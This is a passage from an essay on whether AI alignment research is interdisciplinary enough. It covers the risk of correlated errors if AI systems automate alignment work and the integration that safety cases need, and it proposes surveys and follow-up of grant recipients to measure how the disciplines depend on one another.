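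*Scalable oversight at Resolution* argues that science corrects its errors because different groups work independently, make different mistakes and criticise one another. It raises the concern that automated alignment research would lose this protection if one model or several similar ones did the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises the same concern about correlated evidence. If AI systems take over much of the research, it may become more important for the people who check it to come from several disciplines.

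This is a better argument for pluralism than most that cognitive scientists gave, because it explains what the variety is for. But it holds only if the groups criticise one another. Three groups that never read each other's work might find different flaws and still fail to tell the people who decide whether to release the system.

Safety cases also require closer integration. A safety case that relies on a proof about debate, a training experiment and a study of human judges can fail if any of these is wrong, and the error may lie in an assumption that each discipline thought another had checked. Poor integration slowed progress in cognitive science, but in AI alignment it could lead a company to release a dangerous system because the argument for its safety looked complete. Partial integration might therefore be enough for the field as a whole but not for the teams that write safety cases.

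### What would settle the question

The survey that Schunn and colleagues ran at cognitive science conferences in the mid-1990s is worth repeating with alignment researchers. It could ask every author of a sample of alignment papers what they trained in and which stages of the work they contributed to. Researchers could start with the filtered data that Roytburg and Miller have published, but they would need to add journals, preprints and company reports. A low share of authors from outside computing would confirm the second premise but wouldn't establish the conclusion.

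Following the Alignment Project's first 60 projects would reveal more about whether the connections last. Three years after the grants end, AISI could check how many of the economists and cognitive scientists still publish on alignment, whether they have new co-authors from other disciplines, and who employs them. If most had returned to their previous subjects, the fund would have paid for some useful papers without changing the field.

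Dependence between the disciplines is the hardest thing to measure. One way is to identify which steps in published safety cases would fail without a result from another discipline. Another is to record whether developers change how they collect human judgements after psychologists find a bias in those judgements. If developers repeatedly made such changes, alignment could be well integrated even if nine-tenths of its authors worked in machine learning.
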